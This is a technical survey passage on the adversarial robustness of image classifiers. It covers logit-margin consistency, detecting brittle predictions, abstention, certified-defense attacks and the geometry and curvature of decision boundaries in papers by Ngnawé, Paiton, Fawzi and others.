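A system that has to answer in real time can't run a long attack or a proof on every input. The logit margin, the difference between the two highest logits, takes only one pass through the network. It is only a rough substitute for boundary distance, but Ngnawé and colleagues ask whether it at least puts the inputs of a single model in the right order. Writing m(x) for the logit margin, they call a model margin-consistent if, for every pair of inputs,

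$$r(x_1) \le r(x_2) \iff m(x_1) \le m(x_2)$$

A model is margin-consistent exactly when, for every radius ε and every finite sample, some threshold on the logit margin perfectly separates the brittle inputs from the stable ones. For a margin-consistent model, the logit margin of the brittle input farthest from the boundary is such a threshold. Every other brittle input is at least as close to the boundary, so its logit margin is no larger, while every stable input is farther away and has a larger one.

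Conversely, if logit margin and boundary distance rank even one pair of images in opposite orders, there is a radius at which no margin threshold perfectly separates brittle images from stable ones. Suppose one image has a boundary distance of 5/255 and a logit margin of 2, and another has a distance of 9/255 and a margin of 1. At ε = 7/255, only the first image is brittle, but any threshold that flags it for a low margin also flags the second.

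Most classifiers have a linear last layer, which gives some reason to expect rough margin consistency. This layer takes numbers called features from the layers below and computes each logit as a weighted sum of them, so the distance formula for linear classifiers holds in the space of features. If the weight differences between classes all have about the same length, the logit margin is roughly proportional to the distance to the decision boundary in that space. Using the exact feature distance instead of the logit margin made little difference in Ngnawé and colleagues' tests.

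The lower layers would also have to stretch distances towards the boundary by about the same factor for every image, and Ngnawé and colleagues suggest that adversarially trained networks nearly do. Limiting the stretching would not ensure that images closer to the boundary have smaller logit margins. If the logit margin can change by at most 100 per unit of distance, images at distances of 0.02 and 0.05 can have logit margins of up to 2 and 5. Their margins could then be 1.5 and 1, so the closer image would have the larger margin.

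The experiments covered 32 adversarially trained networks, 19 for CIFAR-10 and 13 for CIFAR-100. For each network, Ngnawé and colleagues estimated the ℓ∞ boundary distance of all 10,000 test images with the FAB attack. They compared robust accuracy under AutoAttack with the share of images that were classified correctly and had an estimated distance of more than 8/255. The two figures differed by 1.3 percentage points on average for CIFAR-10 and 0.48 for CIFAR-100, so the distance estimates are probably good enough for ranking.

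Kendall's τ measures how closely the two rankings match. It is the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in the opposite order. A τ of 0.75 means that the logit margin and the distance agree on 87.5% of pairs (ignoring ties). For 30 of the 32 networks, τ was between 0.68 and 0.85.

They also tested how well the logit margin detects images that are brittle at 8/255. One measure is the AUROC, the probability that a random brittle image has a smaller logit margin than a random stable one. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect test gives 100%. The same 30 networks scored between 93% and 98%. A threshold high enough to catch 95% of the brittle images also flagged between 12% and 33% of the stable ones, depending on the network.

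Suppose 400 of 1,000 images are brittle and the false alarm rate is 20%. The test flags 380 of the brittle images and 120 of the stable ones. Of the 500 images that pass, 20 are brittle. Passing the test lowers the chance that an image is brittle from 40% to 4%, but it doesn't prove that the image is stable. Ngnawé and colleagues suggest using the test to choose which inputs should get a full attack or a formal proof.

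The two networks with low correlations were trained with methods from Ding and colleagues (2020) and Xu and colleagues (2023). Both methods directly increase the distance between the training images and the decision boundary, but two cases are too few to show that this caused the low correlations. Xu and colleagues' network has the third-highest robust accuracy of the 19 CIFAR-10 networks, so a robust network can still have an unreliable logit margin.

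To repair the test, Ngnawé and colleagues trained a small network for each of the two classifiers. Each network takes an image's features and predicts a score that should increase with the image's distance from the decision boundary. The researchers used 5,000 training images whose distances had been estimated in advance, and kept 1,000 of these for validation.

| Network and score | Kendall's τ | AUROC | False alarms when catching 95% |
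|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues' method (CIFAR-10), logit margin | 0.75 | 95.4% | 23.2% |
| Ding and colleagues' network (CIFAR-10), logit margin | 0.28 | 67.5% | 82.6% |
| Ding and colleagues' network (CIFAR-10), learned score | 0.57 | 88.5% | 51.1% |
| Xu and colleagues' network (CIFAR-10), logit margin | 0.43 | 83.3% | 83.4% |
| Xu and colleagues' network (CIFAR-10), learned score | 0.62 | 93.7% | 33.0% |

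The features evidently contained information about distance that the logit margin had lost. But the learned score still wrongly flags half of the stable images as unstable for Ding and colleagues' network, and training it requires first running the slow attack on thousands of images.

Very long training might also weaken the link between logit margin and distance to the decision boundary. If training continues after a network has stopped making errors on its training data, the features of each class tend to gather around a single point. If they collapsed to that point completely, images of the same class would have identical features, which couldn't show which image is closer to the boundary. Ngnawé and colleagues raise this as a possibility and note that features don't collapse completely in practice.

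A more serious doubt is whether the test would catch attackers who know about it. Ngnawé and colleagues report that the adversarial examples from FAB had very small logit margins. For the network trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, 99% of these margins were at or below 0.06, while the threshold for flagging an image was 11.04. This result offers limited reassurance because FAB looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction, so it stops just past the boundary, where two logits are almost equal. An attacker who knew the threshold would use the rest of the perturbation budget to move farther past the boundary and raise the logit margin.

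In a perfectly margin-consistent model, a logit-margin threshold would catch every successful attack within ε, because the attack leaves the image unstable and every unstable image would have a logit margin below the threshold. But a τ of 0.75 means that one pair of images in eight is in the wrong order, and it was measured on ordinary test images, not ones chosen to break the pattern. Ngnawé and colleagues leave specially crafted inputs to future research.

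### Are stable predictions more often right?

The tampering proof shows that the model would have given the original input the same answer. To conclude that the answer is correct, we must also assume that the model was right about the original. Ngnawé and colleagues state that a brittleness score can't be used to determine whether a prediction is wrong, because a brittle input may be on either side of the boundary. For example, a correctly classified 7 and a 1 misclassified as a 7 can both lie just inside the region for "7", at the same distance from the boundary.

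Stability could still be useful evidence if errors were more common near the boundary. Suppose a model classifies 850 of 1,000 images correctly, and 550 of the correct predictions are stable. If 50 of the 150 wrong predictions are also stable, then 550 of 600 stable predictions are right, or 91.7%, which is above the overall accuracy of 85%. But if 120 of the wrong predictions are stable, then only 550 of 670 stable predictions are right, or 82.1%, which is below the overall accuracy. Robust accuracy is 55% in both cases, so it doesn't show whether stable predictions are more reliable than average.

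Margin consistency also limits how much boundary distance can add to the logit margin. In a perfectly margin-consistent model, the images closest to the boundary are exactly those with the smallest logit margins. People already use the logit margin to measure confidence, so refusing to answer on the closest images would catch the same errors as refusing on the least confident predictions.

Detavernier and De Bock (2025), in *Robustness quantification*, measure a different kind of stability, which is how much the model could change, with the input held fixed, before it gave a different answer. A model's learned probabilities are never exactly right, because the training data are limited and the world may have changed since they were collected. The size of these errors is hard to estimate, so Detavernier and De Bock instead calculate how large the errors could be without changing the prediction.

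Their method applies to generative classifiers, which learn a joint probability for every combination of class and features. These classifiers predict the most probable class given the features. For example, a spam filter might look for a single word, "prize". It has learned that half of all emails are spam and that the word appears in 80% of spam and 20% of legitimate emails. For an email that contains the word, the joint probabilities are 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 for spam and 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 for legitimate, so the filter predicts spam with 80% confidence.

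Now suppose that a share δ of each learned distribution could be replaced by anything at all. In the worst case for the prediction, every replacement favours "legitimate", and the two joint probabilities are equal when

$$(1-\delta)\,0.5 \times (1-\delta)\,0.8 \;=\; \big((1-\delta)\,0.5+\delta\big) \times \big((1-\delta)\,0.2+\delta\big)$$

This happens at δ = 3/13, or about 0.23, which is the prediction's robustness value. If a rarer word appeared in 8% of spam and 2% of legitimate emails, the filter's confidence would again be 80%. The robustness value would be only about 0.05, however, because the same error matters more when the learned probabilities are small. The robustness value can therefore distinguish predictions with the same confidence.

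Detavernier and De Bock report that robustness values remained good indicators of reliability when the training set was small or the test data came from a different distribution, while measures of uncertainty became worse indicators. Most of this work used naive Bayes classifiers, which assume that the features are independent within each class.

In *Local Robustness Quantification for Naive Bayes Classifiers and Generative Forests*, Detavernier and De Bock (2026) extended the method to other ways of changing a distribution and tested it on 11 datasets. Besides replacing a share δ, as in the example, they limited either the total amount of probability that moves (total variation) or a measure that penalises changes to unlikely outcomes more heavily (χ² divergence). They also applied the method to generative forests, which average the probabilities from many decision trees.

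To test whether robust predictions are more trustworthy, they discarded the predictions with the lowest robustness and measured the accuracy of the rest. They did the same with six measures of uncertainty, three that use the probabilities of the trained model and three that require training additional models on resampled data. The table gives the range of average accuracies within each group of three:

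| Model and share discarded | Robustness values | Uncertainty, single model | Uncertainty, retrained models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes, 10% | 82.0–82.2% | 82.2–82.3% | 81.9–82.5% |
| Naive Bayes, 75% | 90.5–91.6% | 90.9–91.1% | 91.0–91.3% |
| Naive Bayes, 90% | 91.7–93.1% | 91.4–91.9% | 91.9–92.5% |
| Generative forest, 10% | 83.8–84.0% | 83.8% | 83.6–84.1% |
| Generative forest, 75% | 89.7–89.8% | 84.2% | 87.3–89.9% |
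| Generative forest, 90% | 90.2–90.5% | 81.4–81.5% | 86.8–91.7% |

For naive Bayes, the differences between the measures were small. For generative forests, the predictions with the least uncertainty under the single model were less accurate than average, while the most robust tenth of predictions were about 90% accurate. Retraining sometimes did even better, but it takes more computation and isn't always possible. Detavernier and De Bock decline to name a best measure, because the ranking depends on the model and on how many predictions one discards.

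In these models, robust predictions are right more often, but between 7% and 10% of the most robust tenth of predictions were wrong. The models are also small, with a limited number of possible values for each feature, and the perturbations apply to the models' probabilities. The results don't show that a deep network is more likely to classify an image correctly if the image is far from the decision boundary.

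### Confident predictions that depend on little evidence

A bank's model may approve a loan with 95% confidence and reverse its decision if one field on the form is missing. Cenacchi, Cao and Yang (2026), in *Counterfactual Fragility Certificates*, look for predictions of this kind in tabular data, where inputs may be missing, late or out of date even if nobody has attacked the system. They treat all the columns that come from one original field as a group, and remove a group by replacing its values with neutral ones derived from the training data. Their procedure has four steps:

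1. Remove each group alone and record how much the predicted class's lead shrinks.
2. Remove the groups one after another, starting with the one that caused the largest fall, and record how quickly the lead shrinks and when the prediction changes.
3. Weaken the groups gradually in several ways and record the severity at which each way first changes the prediction.
4. Combine the results into a single score.

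Write A for the average share of the lead lost in step 2, k for the number of groups removed when the prediction changes, and λ for the severity in step 3, which runs from 0 to 1. The score is

$$1 - e^{-u}, \qquad u = \tfrac{1}{3}\Big(A + \tfrac{1}{k} + \text{average of } \tfrac{1}{\lambda}\Big)$$

where a kind of weakening that never changes the prediction contributes zero to the average. The step with partial weakening can easily dominate. If every kind changes the prediction at a quarter of full severity, the average is 4, while 1/k can't exceed 1.

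Cenacchi and colleagues tested the score on seven datasets with linear models, tree-based models and neural networks. They counted a prediction as confident if its probability was at least 90%, and as brittle if random masking, dropout or noise changed it or reduced its lead by at least half. These disturbances were separate from the ones used to calculate the score. The score identified confident but brittle predictions with an AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.434 for ordinary confidence and 0.510, which is close to guessing, for the best of the other standard confidence scores. If people could review only 20% of cases, ranking them by the score would find 88.9% of the brittle ones, compared with 31.8% to 37.4% for confidence and similar scores.

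The comparison favours the new score because the score is itself a stress test and the task was to predict the results of other stress tests. In a more realistic test, using fields that were actually missing or unavailable in the data, the new score's AUROC was 0.81 to 0.83, compared with 0.68 to 0.70 for the best alternative, which ranks groups by how much they contribute to the prediction. The result still supports the narrower point that high confidence is a poor guide to what happens when some of the evidence disappears.

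A brittle prediction in this sense can still be correct. If credit history is what matters for a loan, a good model should change its answer when that history is missing. The "certificate" in the title is a record of one series of tests, not a proof that no small perturbation changes the prediction, and it depends on how someone grouped the fields and what replaced the missing values. Cenacchi and colleagues say so, and add that the method can understate brittleness when several groups contain the same information.

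### Refusing to answer

A system that detects a brittle prediction can pass the case to a person or give no answer. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how many good predictions it refuses and how many bad ones it still accepts. Lee and Vijayan (2025), in *Two out of Three (ToT)*, tested a form of abstention that compares predictions on different views of the same image. The system classifies the whole photograph, then another model finds the object in it, and the classifier makes new predictions from close-ups of the object. If none of these matches the original prediction, the system treats the original as unreliable.

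With five ImageNet classifiers, predictions from the close-ups and the whole image disagreed on about 6% of unaltered images, and accuracy on the remaining images was higher than on the full set. On images that Lee and Vijayan had attacked with PGD or AutoAttack at an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03, the close-ups often led to the same wrong answer as the whole image. With moderately blurred close-ups, the predictions disagreed on more than 80% of the attacked images. But blurring also increased refusals on unaltered images, so the 6% figure does not apply when the close-ups are blurred.

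Lee and Vijayan avoid refusing all these images by deriving a third prediction from the network's hidden features and giving an answer if at least two of the three kinds of prediction agree. Their attacks targeted only the original classifier. An attacker who knew about the check could look for a perturbation that made the network assign the same wrong class to the whole image and the blurred close-ups, and the 80% figure doesn't show how often that would succeed.

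Unfamiliar inputs need a different test, because they can be very far from any decision boundary. If the earlier linear classifier, with 3,072 weights of +0.02 or −0.02, gives a uniform mid-grey image a score of exactly 0, then setting every colour value with a positive weight to its maximum and every other value to zero produces an image that scores 30.7. This image is an ℓ2 distance of 27.7 from the boundary, while the example photograph was only 0.90 away. If the weights have no visible pattern, the image looks like static, yet its prediction is about thirty times as stable as the photograph's.

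Boundary distance may still help as one signal among several. *TriScore* (Gursoy and Mansard, 2026) combines it with a measure of whether the logits look unusual and a test of whether flipping or cropping the image changes the prediction. The method defines a prediction's lead as the highest logit minus the average of the next four. Because two images with the same lead can be at different distances from the boundary, it divides the lead by the length of its gradient, as DeepFool does, but in the space of the network's late features. It then flags images with small distances.

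On four large image classifiers, TriScore had a higher average AUROC than 15 other methods for detecting attacked images, but it was only competitive on standard tests with unfamiliar photographs. As with Lee and Vijayan's check, the attackers didn't try to evade the detector.

### Large certificates for wrong answers

A prediction can be certified as stable and still be wrong, because the model may be wrong throughout the certified ball. Attackers can exploit this. *Breaking Certified Defenses* (Ghiasi, Shafahi and Goldstein, 2020) introduced the Shadow Attack, which makes changes that exceed the usual norm limits but are hard for people to notice. It favours smooth changes in lighting and colour over pixel-by-pixel noise. The altered image ends up well inside the region of a wrong class, where the classifier certifies its prediction with a radius similar to those of ordinary images. The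 attack worked against randomized smoothing and a network with ℓ∞ certificates.

These certificates are mathematically correct, but they don't cover the original photograph, which is outside the certified ball. A large certificate is therefore not evidence that the image is unaltered.

A defender can demand a larger certified radius, but will then reject more genuine images. At a large enough radius, the ball around an image also includes images with a different true class, as Tramèr and colleagues showed for handwritten digits. The defender can instead claim protection only against an attacker who can't move the input farther than ε, which is all the proof supports. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for sensor noise with a known bound, but harder to defend for an image uploaded by a stranger.

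### Test results and legal requirements

Most published robustness figures are averages over a whole test set. Robust accuracy is a fair estimate of the chance that the model will be both right and stable on a new image from the same source. But it doesn't show whether the model is right and stable on a particular image, so testing that image adds information. The estimate may not apply at all if the image comes from a different camera or hospital.

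Ngnawé and colleagues attacked 500 random test images to choose a logit-margin threshold, then used that threshold to estimate robust accuracy on all 10,000. The estimates were close for the margin-consistent networks but inaccurate for the other two.

The EU's AI Act (2024) doesn't specify which kind of evidence a developer needs. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lifecycle. Where appropriate, developers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks, including adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the model err. But the article sets no norm, value of ε or minimum robust accuracy, and it doesn't require a certificate for each prediction.

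The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2 (2023) describes how to use formal methods to assess the robustness of neural networks, including their stability over a specified range of inputs. It lets whoever carries out the assessment choose the range and decide what result is acceptable. A developer can therefore follow the standard and prove stability for a range too small to include the changes a real attacker would make.

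## What output-changing perturbations show about the boundary's shape

Given any perturbation that changes a prediction, we can find a point on the decision boundary by bisecting the line between the original and perturbed inputs. The smallest such perturbation in the ℓ2 norm also shows the boundary's orientation where the two meet, because it normally meets the boundary at a right angle. It takes many perturbations to learn how the boundary curves or how far it is from the original input in other directions.

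### Why the smallest flip is perpendicular

Let δ be the shortest perturbation that takes an input x to the boundary, and let b = x + δ be the point where it arrives. Write g for the lead of the original class over the rival class, so that g is positive at x and zero on the boundary. If the boundary is smooth near b, the argument has three steps:

1. Move along the boundary from b in any direction v. No boundary point is closer to x than b, so the squared distance to x has its minimum at b and its rate of change there, 2v·δ, is zero. This makes δ perpendicular to v.
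2. The lead g stays at zero during the same movement, so its rate of change, ∇g(b)·v, is also zero. The gradient of g is therefore perpendicular to v too.
3. The directions along the boundary take up all but one of the input's dimensions, which leaves a single line perpendicular to all of them. Both δ and ∇g(b) are on that line, and they point opposite ways because g falls on the way from x to b.

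In symbols,

$$\delta = -\,r(x)\,\frac{\nabla g(b)}{\|\nabla g(b)\|_2}$$

The argument fails at a corner where three classes tie, and it can fail if the shortest path to the boundary leaves the allowed pixel range. It also depends on the norm. Suppose the lead is g = 3x₁ + x₂ and equals 1 at the input. The smallest ℓ2 change that flips the prediction lowers x₁ by 0.3 and x₂ by 0.1, which is perpendicular to the boundary. The smallest ℓ∞ change lowers both by 0.25, so it isn't perpendicular to the boundary.

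Boundaries of very different shapes can have the same smallest output-changing perturbation. For example, if an input is at the origin of a plane and the nearest boundary point is one unit straight up, the boundary could be a horizontal line, a circle of radius 1 around the input, or the edge of a tiny disc of radius 0.01 that contains every input of the other class. An input moving at 45° from the vertical would reach the line after 1.41 units and the circle after 1 unit, but would never reach the disc.

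### Slices preserve distances and projections do not

One way to see more of the boundary is to draw a two-dimensional slice. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues describe how to do this. Choose two perpendicular directions u₁ and u₂ of length 1, and colour each point (α₁, α₂) of the picture by the class that the network gives to

$$x + \alpha_1 u_1 + \alpha_2 u_2$$

Two points in the picture that differ by a in the first coordinate and b in the second represent inputs that differ by au₁ + bu₂. The ℓ2 length of this difference is √(a² + b²), the same as the distance between the points in the picture. Because the slice is part of the input space, a reader can measure the distance from x to the boundary in the slice directly on the picture.

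A projection instead flattens points from the whole space onto a plane. In three dimensions, projecting straight down puts (0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 5) on the same spot, although they are 5 units apart. Flattening 3,072 dimensions to two discards 3,070 of them. Inputs of different classes can land on the same spot, and an input's position in the picture is not enough to recover the input.

A slice shows the boundary accurately, but only within its own plane. The nearest boundary in the picture is at distance r(x) only if the plane contains the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues show four slices around one image. The boundary is strongly curved in two of them, almost flat in another, and far from the image in the one that uses random directions.

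### Fifty perpendicular flips

How many independent directions lead to a nearby boundary? Paiton, Schultheiss and colleagues (2026), in *The geometry of neural network decision boundaries*, looked for up to 50 mutually perpendicular flips around each image. Their search has four steps:

1. Find a short perturbation that makes the network misclassify the image and keeps every pixel in its legal range.
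2. Look for another short perturbation that does the same and is perpendicular to the first.
3. Continue in this way, with each new perturbation perpendicular to all the earlier ones.
4. Treat the perturbations as the axes of a subspace, draw 100 random directions within it, and use bisection to find the boundary along each.

The random directions test whether the boundary is also close between the axes. If each of the 50 flips led to a separate, narrow region of another class, most random directions would miss these regions, because a random direction in 50 dimensions is typically about 82° from any given axis.

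Paiton and colleagues used two architectures, ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16, and trained each once in the ordinary way and once adversarially with perturbations of size 0.5. The 100 CIFAR-10 test images included ten from each class, and the networks had classified all of them correctly. For every image, the search found all 50 flips. The table shows how many of the 100 images had a flip within a given ℓ2 length along the first, second and tenth axes. (Paiton and colleagues report accuracies, from which these counts follow.)

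| ℓ2 length | Ordinary, axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 10 | Adversarially trained, axis 1 | Axis 2 | Axis 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 34 | 12 | 5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 95 | 89 | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 7 | 4 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 40 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 94 | 81 |

For the ordinary network, a perturbation of length 0.25 along the tenth axis still changed the output for 89 images. Results for the random directions were similar. The distance to the boundary grew smoothly as the subspace gained dimensions, mostly over the first few. In some subspaces, the boundary was much farther away between the axes than along them, but this was less common.

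Adversarial training moved the boundary farther from the images. The paper's abstract mentions how much distances "reduce" after adversarial training, but its results and the table show an increase. The distances also varied less within each subspace after adversarial training, relative to the longest axis. The training method affected the distances much more than the architecture did.

A linear classifier with ten classes could not produce 50 such flips if the search were exact. Its output depends only on nine weight differences, one for each rival class, and each new flip uses up one of the dimensions they span. After at most nine flips, no remaining direction changes the predicted class's lead over any rival (leaving aside the limits on pixel values). Fifty short flips therefore suggest that the network is far from linear even at these small distances. This evidence is not conclusive because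 the search is approximate, and a flip that is not quite perpendicular to the earlier ones leaves room for later flips to reach the same flat boundary.

As with any attack, the lengths along the axes are only upper bounds. Choosing the nearest flip first can also make later flips longer than necessary or rule them out. For example, with a flat boundary at distance 1 in two dimensions, this greedy method finds a flip of length 1 and then none perpendicular to it. Two perpendicular directions, each at 45° to that first flip, would both reach the boundary at a length of about 1.41.

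The average distances for random directions probably understate the distance to the boundary in the subspace as a whole. Paiton and colleagues recorded only crossings within the legal pixel range, and distant crossings are more likely to fall outside it. The recorded crossings could cover as few as 40% of directions for the ordinary network and 60% for the adversarially trained one.

Fifty dimensions are also only 1.6% of the 3,072. According to the √(d/m) law, the nearest boundary within a randomly chosen 50-dimensional subspace would be about eight times as far away as the smallest perturbation that changes the output. The finding is about 50 directions that someone searched for, and it doesn't show how many more there are.

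The results were less clear for the handwritten digits in MNIST. For more than 95% of the images, the search found fewer than 30 flips, partly because most pixels are already close to black or white. In six-dimensional subspaces around these digits, the ordinary network's boundary was outside the legal range in 90% of directions. Paiton and colleagues tested only these two sets of small images, so it is unknown whether the CIFAR-10 pattern holds for photographs of normal size.

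The legal range also causes a technical problem that affected earlier studies. After adding a perturbation, many programs clip the pixel values, setting those below 0 to 0 and those above 1 to 1, which changes the perturbation's direction. For an image with two pixels, 0.5 and 0.9, the perturbations (0.3, 0.3) and (0.3, −0.3) are perpendicular, but clipping turns the first into (0.3, 0.1), which is only 63° from the second. When Paiton and colleagues repeated two earlier methods on 100 MNIST images, they found no pair of vectors that was still perpendicular after clipping. Earlier counts of "orthogonal" adversarial directions are therefore doubtful. The new search keeps pixels in range without clipping.

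### Which classes are nearby

Each flip also shows which class is on the other side of the boundary. For each image, Paiton and colleagues calculated the entropy of the classes that the 50 flips led to. The entropy is zero if all the flips lead to one class and highest if they divide equally among the other nine classes.

| Original class | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial training | WideResNet, ordinary | WideResNet, adversarial training |
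|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 1.70 | 1.81 | 1.83 | 1.84 |
| Car | 1.01 | 1.26 | 1.47 | 1.44 |
| Bird | 1.72 | 1.59 | 1.69 | 1.63 |
| Cat | 1.56 | 1.97 | 1.53 | 1.41 |
| Deer | 1.41 | 1.98 | 1.55 | 1.80 |
| Dog | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.49 | 1.61 |
| Frog | 1.12 | 1.51 | 1.23 | 1.38 |
| Horse | 1.63 | 1.78 | 1.65 | 1.95 |
| Ship | 1.74 | 1.39 | 1.78 | 1.77 |
| Truck | 1.79 | 1.88 | 1.68 | 1.79 |

Adversarial training raised the entropy for eight of the ten classes in ResNet-50, where the average rose from 1.52 to 1.70, and for six in the larger network, where the average rose from 1.59 to 1.66. For cats, entropy rose in one network and fell in the other. The table supports a modest tendency towards a more even mix, but with ten images per class it is weak evidence about any single class.

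Paiton and colleagues conclude that after adversarial training, the similarity between classes has less influence on which classes lie near an image. However, the individual changes in prediction looked more meaningful. When the adversarially trained network mistook a ship for a car, the perturbation had added shapes that looked like wheels.

### Measuring how the boundary bends

Curvature describes how the boundary turns as one moves along it. Let H be the matrix of second derivatives of the lead g at a boundary point b, and let v be a direction of length 1 along the boundary. The curvature in that direction is

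$$\kappa(v) = -\,\frac{v^{\mathsf T} H v}{\|\nabla g(b)\|_2}$$

With this sign convention, curvature is positive where the boundary bends around the original input and negative where it bends away from it. For example, if g = R² − x₁² − x₂², the boundary is a circle of radius R around the origin. The second derivatives are −2 and the gradient there has length 2R, so the curvature is 1/R. This agrees with the earlier definition based on touching balls, which had no sign.

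At the boundary point nearest to x, positive curvature can't exceed 1/r(x), because if the boundary bent around x more tightly than that, another part of it would be closer to x. Negative curvature, where the boundary bends away from x, has no such limit.

In d dimensions, a decision boundary has d − 1 principal curvatures at each point, or 3,071 for CIFAR-10 images. They are the eigenvalues of a matrix called the shape operator, which describes how the direction perpendicular to the boundary tilts as one moves along it. The matrix's eigenvectors are the directions in which the boundary bends most, next most, and so on.

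In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) calculated curvature profiles of the decision boundary for two small CIFAR-10 networks, LeNet and NiN. They used a DeepFool-style search for the smallest perturbation that changed the prediction to find the nearest boundary point for each of 1,000 images. Most of the curvatures were close to zero, so the boundary was almost flat in most directions. It curved strongly in a few directions, and those curvatures were more often negative than positive.

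The sign of the average curvature is somewhat uncertain because their paper reports it inconsistently. According to the text, average curvature is negative near original images and positive near slightly perturbed ones, but a table lists the opposite signs for 93% to 97% of the points. The paper's detection method is consistent with the text, since it flags an image as perturbed if the estimated average curvature is positive. The rationale is that when an image has barely crossed a bulging boundary, the boundary bends around it. On ImageNet, the best version of the method was more than 95% accurate for GoogLeNet, but its accuracy fell when the perturbations were two or five times as large.

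Paiton and colleagues also found that the decision boundaries of ordinarily trained networks tend to have negative average curvature near original images. For 50 images, they measured curvature at the boundary points along the first ten axes. Every point had both positive and negative principal curvatures. The boundary was more curved within the subspaces spanned by flips than within random subspaces, and more curved between an image and an adversarial example than between two test images.

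Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images and along directions that flipped the prediction. In random subspaces, networks trained with and without it differed less. A smaller check on WideResNet, with ten images and eight axes per image, gave similar results.

Adversarial training changes both the boundary's distance from an image and its curvature, so these measurements don't prove that flattening the boundary makes a network robust. Moving a flat boundary closer to an image would make the network less robust without changing the curvature.

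#### Did earlier studies use the wrong formula?

Paiton and colleagues argue that earlier formulas for curvature were wrong, and they tested those formulas on spheres, where every principal curvature should be 1/R for radius R. For a sphere of radius 1 in five dimensions, a formula from Poole and colleagues (2016) was off by 0.2 on average. Four correct curvatures and one extra zero would give exactly this error, and the same holds for every sphere in the test. The zero belongs to the direction perpendicular to the surface, so it isn't one of the boundary's principal curvatures. Dropping it leaves the correct values, and in 3,072 dimensions it hardly affects the average.

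The formula in Moosavi-Dezfooli's 2019 thesis had a much larger error, about 72 on the same sphere. It removes the perpendicular direction by subtracting a matrix built from the gradient, which works only if the gradient has length 1. Fawzi and colleagues give the same formula. Their results may still be correct if their program first rescaled the gradient to length 1, and Paiton and colleagues concede that the earlier calculations could have been right for the cases they covered.

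#### Boundaries made of flat pieces

Second derivatives are also a poor measure of how a ReLU network's boundary bends, because the boundary consists of flat pieces that meet at creases where neurons switch on or off. The curvature is zero on each piece and undefined at the creases. *The Geometry of Deep Networks* (2019) instead measures bending by the angle between adjoining pieces.

Paiton and colleagues avoided the problem by training networks with ELU, a smoother activation function, with little effect on accuracy. Their curvature results therefore apply directly only to smooth networks. A ReLU network's boundary could have much the same shape on a larger scale, but Paiton and colleagues leave testing this to future work.

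### Directions that many images share

Although each output change involves a single image, decision boundaries may curve in the same directions near many images. Fawzi and colleagues found the directions in which the boundary curved most near 100 training images and combined them into a ranked list of shared directions. Near 1,000 images not used to make the list, LeNet's boundary was much more curved along the first few shared directions than along random ones. The shared directions looked like small patches of parallel stripes, similar to the patterns that edge detectors respond to.

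The first 200 shared directions span a subspace with about 6.5% of the dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. Fawzi and colleagues measured how much of the length of various perturbations was inside it:

| Perturbation | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Small shift of the image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Smallest flip found by DeepFool | 0.64 | 0.60 |

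Squaring these figures gives the share of squared length inside the shared subspace: about 40% for a typical flip, 6% for random noise and 1% for the difference between two images. LeNet made many more errors when the researchers added noise only within the subspace than when they added equally strong noise outside it. Large differences between images therefore lie mostly outside the directions to which the network is sensitive.

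In 2017, Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues described universal perturbations, single changes that each alter the predictions for many images. Shared directions in the geometry of the decision boundary help to explain them. If the boundaries near those images were oriented and bent in unrelated ways, one perturbation would be unlikely to push so many of the images across.

To build a universal subspace, researchers look for perpendicular directions that change the predictions for many images, even if each image has a shorter flip. Paiton and colleagues instead looked for the nearest boundary around one image at a time. The 50 axes for a frog may therefore differ from the 50 for a truck, so their result doesn't show that all images share a 50-dimensional subspace.

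Modas (2022), in *Robustness and invariance properties of image classifiers*, links the distance to the decision boundary with the features in the training data. He finds that networks strongly tend to ignore features that don't help to distinguish the classes, and that adversarial training seems to use this tendency to make networks more robust.

### Persistence and crossing angles

Another way to study the boundary's shape is to add random noise to images on each side of it. *Persistent Classification* (Bell, Glickenstein and colleagues, 2024) defines the 0.7-persistence of an image as the largest noise level σ up to which at least 70% of noisy copies keep its class. By the formula for average-case robustness, persistence is about 1.9 times the distance to a flat boundary. An image three units from the boundary would have a persistence of 5.7, and an adversarial example one unit beyond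 the boundary would have 1.9.

Bell and colleagues attacked goldfinch photographs from ImageNet and found that, for the network VGG16, average persistence was 0.0146 for the original images and 0.0011 for the adversarial examples. For AlexNet, the averages were 0.0155 and 0.0049. On MNIST, the averages for the largest convolutional network they tested were 0.79 and 0.09. For a single-layer network with strong regularisation, the adversarial examples had the higher average, 12.22 compared with 1.92 for the originals, because the attacks had to change the digits so much that the altered digits ended up far inside the new region.

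An adversarial example may have low persistence because it is closer to the boundary than the original image was, so low persistence alone doesn't show that the boundary is curved. Bell and colleagues therefore also followed the straight line from a goldfinch photograph to an adversarial example that VGG16 classified as an indigo bunting. Persistence dropped sharply where the line crossed the boundary, which they attribute to curvature in favour of the original class. If the boundary were flat, persistence would fall to zero at the crossing and rise at the same rate on the other side. The difference between the two sides is therefore the evidence for curvature, and it suggests that the boundary bends around the adversarial example. This is the negative curvature that Fawzi and colleagues describe.

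Bell and colleagues also measured the angle at which lines between two test images, and lines from test images to adversarial examples, cross the boundary. They found each crossing point by bisection, projected 5,000 nearby points onto the boundary, and calculated the direction perpendicular to all the differences between those points and the crossing point. Both kinds of line crossed at a slant, although the lines to adversarial examples came closer to a right angle.

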